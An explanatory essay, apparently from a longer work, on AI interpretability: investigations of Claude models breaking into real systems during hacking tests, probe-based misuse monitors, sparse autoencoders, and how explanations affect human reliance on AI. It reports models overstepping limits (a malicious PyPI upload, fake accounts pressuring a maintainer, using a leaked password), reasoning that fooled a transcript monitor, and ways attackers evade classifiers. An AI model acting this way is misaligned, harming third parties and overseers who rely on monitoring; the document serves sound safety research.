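On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had attacked real companies during capture-the-flag exercises, which test hacking skills by having a model break into a practice network and retrieve hidden data. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic said at the time that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation.

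Anthropic withdrew this explanation six weeks later. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written. By then investigators had searched about 481 million transcripts and added a fourth incident to the original three. They had also studied the first three in depth, using the written reasoning, follow-up questions, replays with altered evidence, and two tools that read activations.

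The worst incident involved Claude Mythos 5. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed, after spending hundreds of steps looking for an email address and a phone number to register with. Throughout the incident, it wrote that all this was a simulation. Fifteen outside systems installed its code, apparently all belonging to security companies that scan new packages. One of them leaked a password, which the model used to enter that company's live database.

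The strongest evidence against that belief came from fairly simple experiments. Investigators showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident by itself, and the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly written that the systems were real for only 1% of its actions. The investigators also replayed the moment when it committed to the upload. When they gave it stronger evidence that the internet was real, it wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from using the original route.

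In another set of replays, the investigators reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40% when three of its turns came between the two. Its own recent activity seems to have made it more likely to continue.

Anthropic then asked whether the activations contained doubts that the model had not written down. A tool called the template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word in ordinary text. When the model described its environment as simulated, the activations resembled those before words such as "perhaps" and "probably" at 11.6% of tokens, compared with 8.2% in matched text. A natural language autoencoder gave a similar hint. For 44 (19%) of the 234 actions in which the model called its environment simulated, the autoencoder's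 output described something as real, although nothing in the surrounding text did.

Both numbers are hard to interpret. The difference of 3.4 percentage points is small, and "real" may have a weaker sense in some of the descriptions. In one, a real payment page had loaded, but a verbalizer might produce the same description for a convincing fake. It would help to know how often such descriptions appear when the environment is simulated.

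The investigators also found signs that the model was making excuses in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) in which Mythos 5 had said that its actions were harmless. An answer counted if at least ten tokens had descriptions of excuse-making in at least three of five attempts. One description read "building a justification for continuing", but it may only summarise the text, because the model was writing an argument for continuing. Anthropic says the internal evidence is inconclusive by itself and only weakly suggests a gap between what the model wrote and what it represented.

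In the second incident, an unreleased research model lost its target when the practice machine shut down after 24 hours. The model ran many tests to check whether the internet it could reach was real, concluded that this internet was a sealed copy, and broke into neighbouring systems. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. That may have been luck, since it stopped in only 5.5% of replays from the same point.

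The activations were more informative at one moment in this transcript, after the model had established that its internet access was real. The descriptions of them consistently showed the model constructing reasons to carry on. Anthropic found no sign elsewhere in the model's reasoning of a hidden belief that the environment was real. The investigators also asked the model whether it would continue if it knew that its target was real. In 210 answers it said no and then continued anyway, and 10 of these had stable signs of excuse-making. Answers in which the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped had none, but this difference could be due to chance. If the comparison used only the 15 remaining answers in which the model had said no, the chance of finding no such signs would be nearly one half even if they were equally common in both groups.

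In the third incident, transcripts and replays were enough to show that Claude Opus 4.7 was mistaken about what it had permission to do. The model found a company with almost the same name as the fictional one in its exercise. It wrote openly that the company was real, but assumed that it was part of the exercise. When investigators replayed the moment it found the site, the model went on to interact with the real system 69% of the time. That fell to 23% when they added a banner saying that access was forbidden, and to zero when they added a stronger note from the operator. Proof that the business was several years old made no difference.

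Anthropic has studied the fourth incident less closely. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to end the task, but the command for doing so did not work. It then broke into a stranger's machine.

Overall, the internal evidence added little to what the replays had already established. Anthropic trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience with them, and is less sure of the replays and the activation tools. That ranking is a little surprising given the retraction in the same report. Written reasoning also misled one of the company's safeguards, a monitoring system that reads transcripts afterwards. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the investigators removed the reasoning and left only the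 messages and actions, the monitor flagged about 50%.

The investigation also left the source of the biased reasoning unknown. Mild forms of it appeared in about 2 to 4% of training episodes for recent models, but did not become more common as training went on. Adding more alignment exercises to training reduced the problem. This outcome is much less satisfying than the diagnosis of the Russian replies, where the researchers could point to the faulty examples.

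### The UK test and the newer models

Those four incidents happened in tests run by Anthropic. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) found another in July 2026 during its own tests. This time the testers had deliberately given the models internet access. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI reported that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of 43 runs in which the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people or organisations.

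The two organisations investigated separately and published on the same day. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But they disagreed about why newer models had behaved better. The newer models might have been trained better, or they might have detected that they were being tested.

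Transcripts are a poor way to settle this, because both explanations predict the same good behaviour. Activations could help, but only if researchers can also tell how suspecting a test affects a model. This effect varies. Suspicion seems to have made Sonnet 4.5 behave better in the blackmail test, but in the break-ins, the idea that everything was simulated served as a reason to behave worse.

Anthropic met the same difficulty when it built a simulated version of the PyPI incident. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had written that the situation was fake in some way. Since it was fake, nobody can say how many of these models would have stopped if it had been real.

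### Growing demand, limited access

Lindsey cites investigations like these as one reason for his team's new priorities at Anthropic. He adds that the company has to explain to the public why models misbehave. So far, there is stronger evidence of demand for such explanations than of the tools' ability to provide them.

His other main reason is that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The shutdown study worked because Gemini's reasoning gave the investigators a good lead. If models write down less of their reasoning, investigators will have fewer such leads, and even an imperfect view of the activations will be more useful.

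The same developments make it more important who examines the models. Reading activations requires access to the model itself, which companies rarely give to outsiders. In nearly all the cases above, the company that built the model also chose the transcripts, ran the tools and decided what to publish. Anthropic did publish results that reflect badly on it, including the retraction and the full transcript of the PyPI incident. Outsiders can use that transcript to check Anthropic's interpretation of what Mythos 5 wrote, but they cannot check its interpretation of the activations.

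In one sign of change, Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate the four incidents. METR gets wide access to transcripts and can interview employees, who may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

In November 2026 Goodfire agreed to examine OpenAI's models. An outside company with access to a leading commercial model's activations could test a developer's account of an incident in ways that people with only transcripts cannot. But The Information reported that the two companies had also discussed an acquisition. If OpenAI bought Goodfire, OpenAI would again be examining its own models.

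## Probes as safety monitors, and how they compare with sparse autoencoders

Most of the tools that Anthropic used to investigate its break-ins need too much compute to run on every conversation. Linear probes need so little that Anthropic and Google have built them into the systems that protect their commercial models from misuse. Probes have also beaten sparse autoencoders in several direct comparisons, which helped persuade Google DeepMind's interpretability team to change its plans.

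### What a probe computes

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the activation, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If *h* is (2, 1), *w* is (1.5, −0.5) and *b* is −2, the total is 3 − 0.5 − 2 = 0.5, and the probe gives a probability of 0.62.

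To train the probe, researchers leave the model unchanged and adjust only *w* and *b* to reduce the average loss on labelled examples. The loss is −log *p* for a harmful example and −log(1 − *p*) for a harmless one. A probability of 0.62 gives a loss of 0.47 if the example is harmful and 0.97 if it is harmless.

The model computes its activations anyway, so the formula above is the only extra work. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe reading every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

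### Why false alarms matter so much

Suppose a company handles a million conversations a day, and 100 of them are attempts at serious misuse. Its monitor catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will then raise 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so less than 1% of its alarms are real. In general:

share of alarms that are real = *rd* / (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

where *r* is the rate of misuse, *d* is the share of misuse the monitor catches, and *f* is its false-alarm rate. Catching all 100 attempts would raise the share only to about 1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.05% would raise it to 15%.

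Whether 15% is good enough depends on what the company does after an alarm. Refusing to answer 500 innocent users out of a million is a fairly small nuisance, but closing their accounts would be a serious mistake.

A company can get a low false-alarm rate without running a large classifier on every conversation by using a cascade, in which a probe screens everything and passes the conversations it flags to the classifier. Suppose the probe flags 98 of the 100 attempts and 5% of the harmless conversations, or about 50,000. If the classifier then confirms 90 of the 98 and wrongly flags 1% of the 50,000, or 500, the result is the same as with the 0.05% monitor, but the classifier reads only about 5% of the traffic. This is a little optimistic, because conversations that confuse a probe are probably harder than average for the classifier too.

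### Anthropic's cascade

Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade to stop jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It judges each reply together with the request. An earlier system judged replies separately from requests, and attackers beat it by having the model refer to chemicals as "food flavorings".

The training labels apply to whole conversations, but the probe has to judge a reply while the model is still writing it. This is a problem when two conversations begin in the same way and only one becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% throughout the shared beginning, although nothing in it is harmful. The researchers therefore made two changes:

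- They averaged the probe's totals over 16 tokens, so that one odd token could not trigger an alarm.
- They weighted the loss at each token in proportion to e raised to the averaged total. If the totals at two tokens are −3 and 2, the weights are 0.7% and 99.3%, so the probe pays almost nothing for treating the first token as harmless.

On about 7,000 exchanges written by human attackers, the best probe missed about 1.4% of successful attacks. It did better than a small separate classifier and almost as well as a larger one based on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged harmless scientific questions more often. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than combining the two separate classifiers, because the probe tended to make different mistakes. This suggests that activations contain information that a classifier can't easily get from the text.

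In the final system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku classifier during a month-long trial. The system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal and used about a fortieth as much compute as the team's earlier single classifier. Compute use fell roughly eightfold with the move to a probe-based cascade, and the rest of the saving came from earlier changes, including newer models and a more efficient pipeline.

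The paper compares the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported for the first version of these classifiers. But two of the team's later systems had even lower rates without a probe, at 0.036% and 0.038%. The probe's main benefit was therefore that it needed little computation.

It is less clear how much safer the new system is. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older system. At the older rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on all eight target questions. The paid programme had not found one for the previous cascade either, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

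### Google's probes and long prompts

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to detect because they resemble ordinary security and programming questions. The team's findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

Long prompts were the main technical problem. A plain linear probe averages its scores over all the tokens, so a short attack in a long document may barely change the result. If 100 tokens of an attack score 5 and the other 9,900 tokens score −1, the average is −0.94, which looks harmless. The team's chosen probe calculates a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest one, which would be 5 here. Before scoring, it passes each activation through a small neural network, so it is not strictly linear.

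The table compares both probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that the researchers instructed to spot attacks:

| Error | Plain linear probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
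| Missed attacks spread over several messages | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks that another model had disguised as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Overall, the chosen probe did slightly worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Taking the highest score gives a probe more chances to make a mistake on a long prompt. One probe of this kind raised false alarms on 82% of harmless long prompts.

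When Kramár and colleagues set the alarm thresholds, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare. Their cascade uses two thresholds. It accepts prompts whose probe score is below the lower one, flags those whose score is above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. The cascade sent 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars are wide.

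The last row of the table is the most worrying because it shows that an attacker who disguises a request has a good chance of getting past the probe. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Probes may have an advantage against attacks written in cipher, which they detected better than language models did in research the paper cites. This may be because the guarded model has to decode a message before it can answer.

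### Detecting invented facts

Probes can also detect mistakes that don't involve deception. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) used them to find people, places and other specific things that a model had invented. On long answers, linear probes scored above 0.85 on the ranking measure used for the X-ray models, where guessing scores 0.5. Probes trained together with a small set of extra weights in the model scored above 0.89. A common baseline, which treats the model's uncertainty about its next token as a warning sign, scored between about 0.65 and 0.74. This baseline scored much higher on short trivia questions, up to 0.94, so probes improve on it most in long answers.

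At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the best probes found about two thirds of the invented items. If a long answer mentions 50 items and 5 are invented, such a probe would flag about 3 of the invented ones and 4 or 5 of the real ones. The probe would be useful for marking items a reader should check, but it is far too inaccurate for deleting them automatically.

Training a model against a probe can make the probe unreliable, because the training may change the activations the probe reads without changing the behaviour it was meant to detect.

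### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Many researchers expected sparse autoencoders to improve on probes. A probe can use any pattern that separates the training examples, even a coincidental one. A classifier that uses a few recognisable sparse autoencoder features should be less likely to rely on coincidental patterns, and should therefore work better on new kinds of data.

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea on harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open model. They trained classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks not used in training. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

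The linear probe scored 0.999 on the new data, where 1 is perfect. A classifier using a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. A classifier using about 20 features did almost perfectly on familiar data but clearly worse than the probe on new data, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new data than one trained on the original activations, so the reconstructions were missing some of the relevant information.

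One task could be a poor test of the method, so the broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) is more convincing. It covered 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had appeared on a front page or whether an athlete played basketball. For each task, the researchers took whichever of five ordinary kinds of classifier did best on validation data and scored it on test data. They then repeated the process with autoencoder classifiers as an extra option. They picked an autoencoder classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly.

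Kantamneni and colleagues then tried conditions that should have favoured autoencoders. Autoencoders gave no average gain with very few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, such as text in another language, the autoencoder classifiers often did worse than ordinary ones. The researchers recall in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that they had wanted autoencoders to win and that several early results looked promising, but the advantage disappeared each time they found a stronger baseline.

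Both studies were about detecting a concept. *AxBench* (2025) also covers steering, such as making a model bring a given concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. Simple baselines beat sparse autoencoders at steering too.

### Discovery, labels and later improvements

The *AxBench* result now looks less final. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled examples to choose and name the autoencoder's features, and came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, which fine-tunes a small number of extra weights. The original features may therefore have been better than their labels. But the same examples could train a probe, so needing them to find the right feature removes much of the reason for using an autoencoder.

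Neel Nanda, whose team ran the harmful-request study, still calls autoencoders "actually pretty great" for discovery in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. In that study, one of the autoencoder features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless training examples included questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team corrected the data before training the final classifiers, so the probe that outperformed the autoencoders was trained on data they had helped correct. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults by reading the texts that an ordinary probe scored highest.

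Samuel Marks, who led the auditing game at Anthropic, objected that these experiments do not test the main claims about autoencoders. He argued that even a perfect dictionary of a model's concepts might not produce better classifiers, because a simple rule based on a few concepts may not generalise best. He sees the negative results as evidence about interpretability in general, because a problem that an ordinary classifier can solve does not require an explanation.

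He sees the most value in problems where researchers know what they want to remove but cannot collect data that isolates it. For example, his team used autoencoder features to stop a classifier from relying on gender, without any examples labelled by gender. He concedes that deleting gendered words also worked well, so the task was easier than it had seemed. Another participant in the discussion doubted that such problems would be common if developers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

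Researchers have also kept improving the autoencoders. One difficulty is that an ordinary autoencoder lists features for every token, so even a short transcript can produce thousands. In June 2026 Anthropic described a version trained on the average activation over a whole message. In one test, a model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it (the correct answer is 88). The ordinary autoencoder's strongest features were about numbers and arithmetic, while the new one's strongest feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

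A language model judge preferred the new features as a full description of a message 77% of the time. They were worse for picking the right message out of ten (74% compared with 95%) because they contained fewer specific words. These preliminary results only compare two kinds of autoencoder, so they do not show whether either is more useful than asking a language model to summarise the message, which most auditors would try first.

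### DeepMind's change of strategy

Smith and colleagues announced in March 2025 that they would give basic research on autoencoders a lower priority, partly because of their own result. Several other teams had also reported similar failures, and successes against good baselines were rare and mostly in narrow settings. The group argued that if autoencoders were a big advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they outperform other methods.

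*A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, published in December 2025, turned this lesson into a general strategy. The team had spent much of 2024 making autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features, but later decided that it had learned little from these scores about whether the tool was useful. It now wants each project to have a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards a larger goal. For example, if the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently in tests, the proxy task might be to suppress a current model's awareness that it is being tested. A simple steering vector did this better than autoencoders for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team still allows curiosity-driven research, but aims to spend only about two weeks on it before looking for a task that could confirm the findings.

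The team considers the practical approach one bet among several, and does not argue that others should stop trying to understand models completely. But it thinks an additional researcher would probably achieve more with the practical approach. One critic replied that such planning steers people away from important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how people would use their theories. Others answered that most progress comes from gradual improvements.

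Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argued for fully understanding models in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also from December 2025. He compares testing a model from the outside to debugging software by printing a few values at a time. Each test gives only a little information, so it is easy to keep a wrong assumption, whereas looking at the whole mechanism can correct many at once. He also expects future AI to be very different from current models. A method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning, but someone who understands why it works has a better chance of seeing the failure coming.

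Gao agrees that the field needs ways to measure progress, and thinks it has them. Researchers can replace part of a model with their explanation of it and measure how much worse the model performs. He admits that every existing method scores zero by the strictest measures. His evidence of progress comes from small models that his team trained to have very few connections. About half a dozen neurons and attention channels in these models can explain a simple behaviour, whereas a well-known 2022 circuit for a behaviour of similar complexity had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. But the team built these models to be easy to understand, and nobody has shown that the approach works for a large commercial model.

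A sceptic in the discussion argued that full understanding is impossible even in principle. To be certain of one answer about a model, a person would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model, and backup pathways make this hard in practice. If the aim is only a fairly reliable answer, it is unclear how the ambitious approach differs from the pragmatic one.

Comparisons between probes and autoencoders cannot settle Gao's argument, which is about later models, because they measure what the tools can do now. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on large-scale behavioural testing in the near term and also invest seriously in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail. This seems reasonable, although the long-term benefits of interpretability are still a forecast.

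### Does a probe explain anything?

Marks does not count a probe as interpretability if people use it only as a classifier, and the misuse monitors fit that description. They read a model's activations, but their developers judge them like any other filter, by missed attacks, false alarms and cost. The probes in these systems have changed products, which few explainability methods have done, but nobody had to understand what the probes detect.

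A model may not use the information that a probe finds in its activations, as the insurer's anger probe showed. A probe may also combine several concepts. Smith and colleagues suggest that theirs may have done so because the model has no single concept of harmful intent. In the same discussion as Marks, another researcher reported that directions from trained probes classified well but were of little use for steering or ablation. Subtracting one group's average activations from the other's worked for both purposes, so the direction that best separates two groups can differ from the one that influences the model.

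Researchers can learn more from a probe by changing the model's activations along the probe's direction or by reading the texts that score highest, but a live monitor does neither. When it blocks a chemistry student's harmless question, the probe's score may show where in the conversation the alarm began, but not what caused the false alarm.

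## Explanations given to people who decide with AI advice

A developer who doubts an explanation can change the model and see whether the output changes. A doctor given an AI model's diagnosis usually can't do this, and she may have only a few minutes to decide whether to follow the diagnosis. An explanation helps her if it makes her more likely to follow good advice and less likely to follow bad advice. In several experiments, however, explanations have made people more likely to follow advice whether it was good or bad.

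### Over-reliance, and doing better than either alone

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) defines over-reliance as the percentage of an AI's wrong predictions that a person accepts. A person who accepts eight out of ten wrong predictions has an over-reliance of 80%. Under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. Researchers need to measure both, because anyone can avoid over-reliance by ignoring the AI altogether.

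Someone who gets the balance right can do better with the AI than either would alone, which researchers call complementary performance. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment in which an AI classified 73% of bird pictures correctly and people working alone classified 81%. People who saw the AI's advice reached 90%. In general:

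team accuracy = *ar* + (1 − *a*)*w*

Here *a* is the share of cases on which the AI is right, *r* is how often the person's final answer is right in those cases, and *w* is how often it is right when the AI is wrong. Out of 100 bird pictures, the AI is right on 73 and wrong on 27. People would get 90 right if, for example, they were right on 71 of the 73 and 19 of the 27. They would get 73 right if they accepted all the advice and 81 if they ignored it all.

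The same experiment had a different result with fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%, so those with advice would have done better to accept every recommendation. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it.

### When explanations mostly persuade

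Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that most earlier studies had used AI systems much more accurate than their users. Explanations raised people's accuracy in those studies, but always following the AI's advice would have raised it further. An explanation that encouraged blind trust would therefore have looked useful.

Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some worked alone. Others saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, such as 63%. The remaining groups also saw an explanation, given as highlighted text for the reviews and as a short argument for the logic questions.

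On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84%. When people saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score, they were right 89% of the time. Also highlighting the words that had most influenced the AI did not significantly change their accuracy, which was 88%. Explanations, including those written by a person, did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

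This average concealed two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects can nearly cancel out, as in an invented example where an AI with the same 84% accuracy judges 1,000 reviews, getting 840 right and 160 wrong. Without explanations, people end up right on 95% of the 840 and 58% of the 160, or 891 in total. With explanations, the rates are 97% and 48%, and the total is 892. Overall accuracy barely changes, although over-reliance rises from 42% to 52%.

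Book reviews were an exception. Highlighted words improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes there were obvious to people. Participants also learned the right answer after each review, so they could see the AI's mistakes and rely on it less.

The team also tried showing people the case against a recommendation whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases. But doubting the AI's answer does not help much if people can't find the right answer themselves, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

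Medical professionals have had similar difficulties. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The clinicians saw each patient's symptoms, test results and chest X-ray. They diagnosed two cases without AI and six with an AI's predictions, three of which came from deliberately biased models. A randomly chosen group of clinicians also saw heatmaps of the X-rays.

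| AI predictions shown | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about 2.3 points of the loss (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have helped a little, but clinicians who saw them still did clearly worse than without any AI.

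Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps did contain a warning, because they highlighted irrelevant signs of age, such as low bone density. The researchers who exposed the COVID-19 shortcuts also started with suspicious heatmaps, but they could compare many images and edit them. A clinician assessing three biased predictions had much less evidence.

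Heatmaps also added little when the AI was not deliberately biased. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The second increase was not statistically significant.

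Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured effects with Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how much scores vary). On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). With a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, these would be a gain of 6.4 points and a loss of 2.3.

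In the studies Vaccaro and colleagues compared, whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because experiments with and without explanations also differ in other ways, and the results varied enormously. Explanations may help with some tasks or some kinds of AI, but there were too few studies to detect this. Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the combination outperformed both the person and the AI working alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

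This pattern is discouraging because AI models keep improving. As they become more accurate, people have fewer mistakes to catch, and the remaining ones may be harder to recognise.

A more recent experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026), fits this picture fairly well. It tested written explanations of advice based on more than one kind of data. Explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Appropriate reliance, which counts both accepting right advice and overriding wrong advice, rose by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented its advice. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. A small general increase in trust could produce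 much the same result.

### When an explanation makes checking easy

Vasconcelos and colleagues doubt that over-reliance is inevitable. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against the benefit of getting the answer right. In many experiments, checking the explanation takes about as much work as doing the task. For example, a person who has to read a passage to answer a question saves little effort by reading a long explanation of the AI's answer. On this view, explanations should reduce over-reliance when they make checking the AI much easier than doing the task alone.

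To test this, the researchers asked 340 people to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half of the participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so they could check the suggestion by following the line. The other half had to search for a route themselves.

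On mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, the drawn route made no notable difference to over-reliance. On mazes of 50 by 50, which take much longer to search, it reduced over-reliance. Further experiments supported the same account. Over-reliance fell more with explanations that were easier to check, such as a drawn route instead of a written list of turns, and it also fell when the researchers paid more for correct answers.

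This is good evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance, but the maze is an unusually favourable case. A drawn route contains everything needed to verify the answer, and anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. A heatmap of an X-ray doesn't prove in the same way that the patient has pneumonia. The AI's explanations were also simulated, so a wrong suggestion always came with a visible error, whereas a real model may give a wrong answer with an explanation that looks sound.

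Explanations can also help people learn to do a task themselves. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) taught two chess tactics to people recruited online. During practice, a program recommended a move when they made a mistake. One group saw only the move. A placebo group also got an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous." The third group got an explanation they could use later, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." All three groups then solved new puzzles without help.

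The researchers scored each puzzle by speed and number of moves:

score = 1 / √(moves × seconds)

The average test score was 0.129 with useful explanations, 0.102 with empty ones and 0.110 with none. A perfect solution, which takes two moves, would earn these scores if completed in about 30, 48 and 41 seconds, respectively. Useful explanations were significantly better than empty ones but not significantly better than none. The test scores come from only 70 people, after the researchers excluded 163 of 371 attempts as unfinished, too slow or full of mistakes. Researchers wrote the explanations, so the study shows what good explanations can do but doesn't test whether software can produce them. Nobody had advice during the test, so it measured learning rather than reliance, much like the experiment with AlphaZero's puzzles and four grandmasters.

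The participants' opinions were a poor guide to these differences. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups, and people did not rate useful explanations as having more explanatory power than empty ones. During practice, the placebo group scored significantly higher than the group without explanations, but this advantage disappeared in the test. Bansal and colleagues found a similar mismatch on beer reviews, where 70% of people found the AI useful when it gave human-written explanations that changed with its confidence, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score, although their accuracy was no better. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) therefore recommends measuring people's performance and how well they recover from errors, as well as their confidence and trust.

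### Sources and reasoning from chatbots

Chatbots can support their answers with sources or written reasoning, which are easier to read than a heatmap. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions first alone and then with a language model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and changes for the better outnumbered changes for the worse by almost five to one.

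When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted the model's advice 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% of the time with one. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer 8% of the time without a supporting citation and 65% of the time with one.

These figures may overstate the effect of the citations. Physicians judged whether each citation supported the advice, and someone who finds an answer convincing may judge its sources more generously. Wrong advice with a plausible source may also be more common on difficult questions. The result is still worrying, because people usually advise chatbot users to check sources.

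The best evidence in favour of written reasoning comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. All four groups diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI advice, one saw only GPT-4's diagnosis, one saw its five most likely diagnoses with brief justifications, and one saw its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

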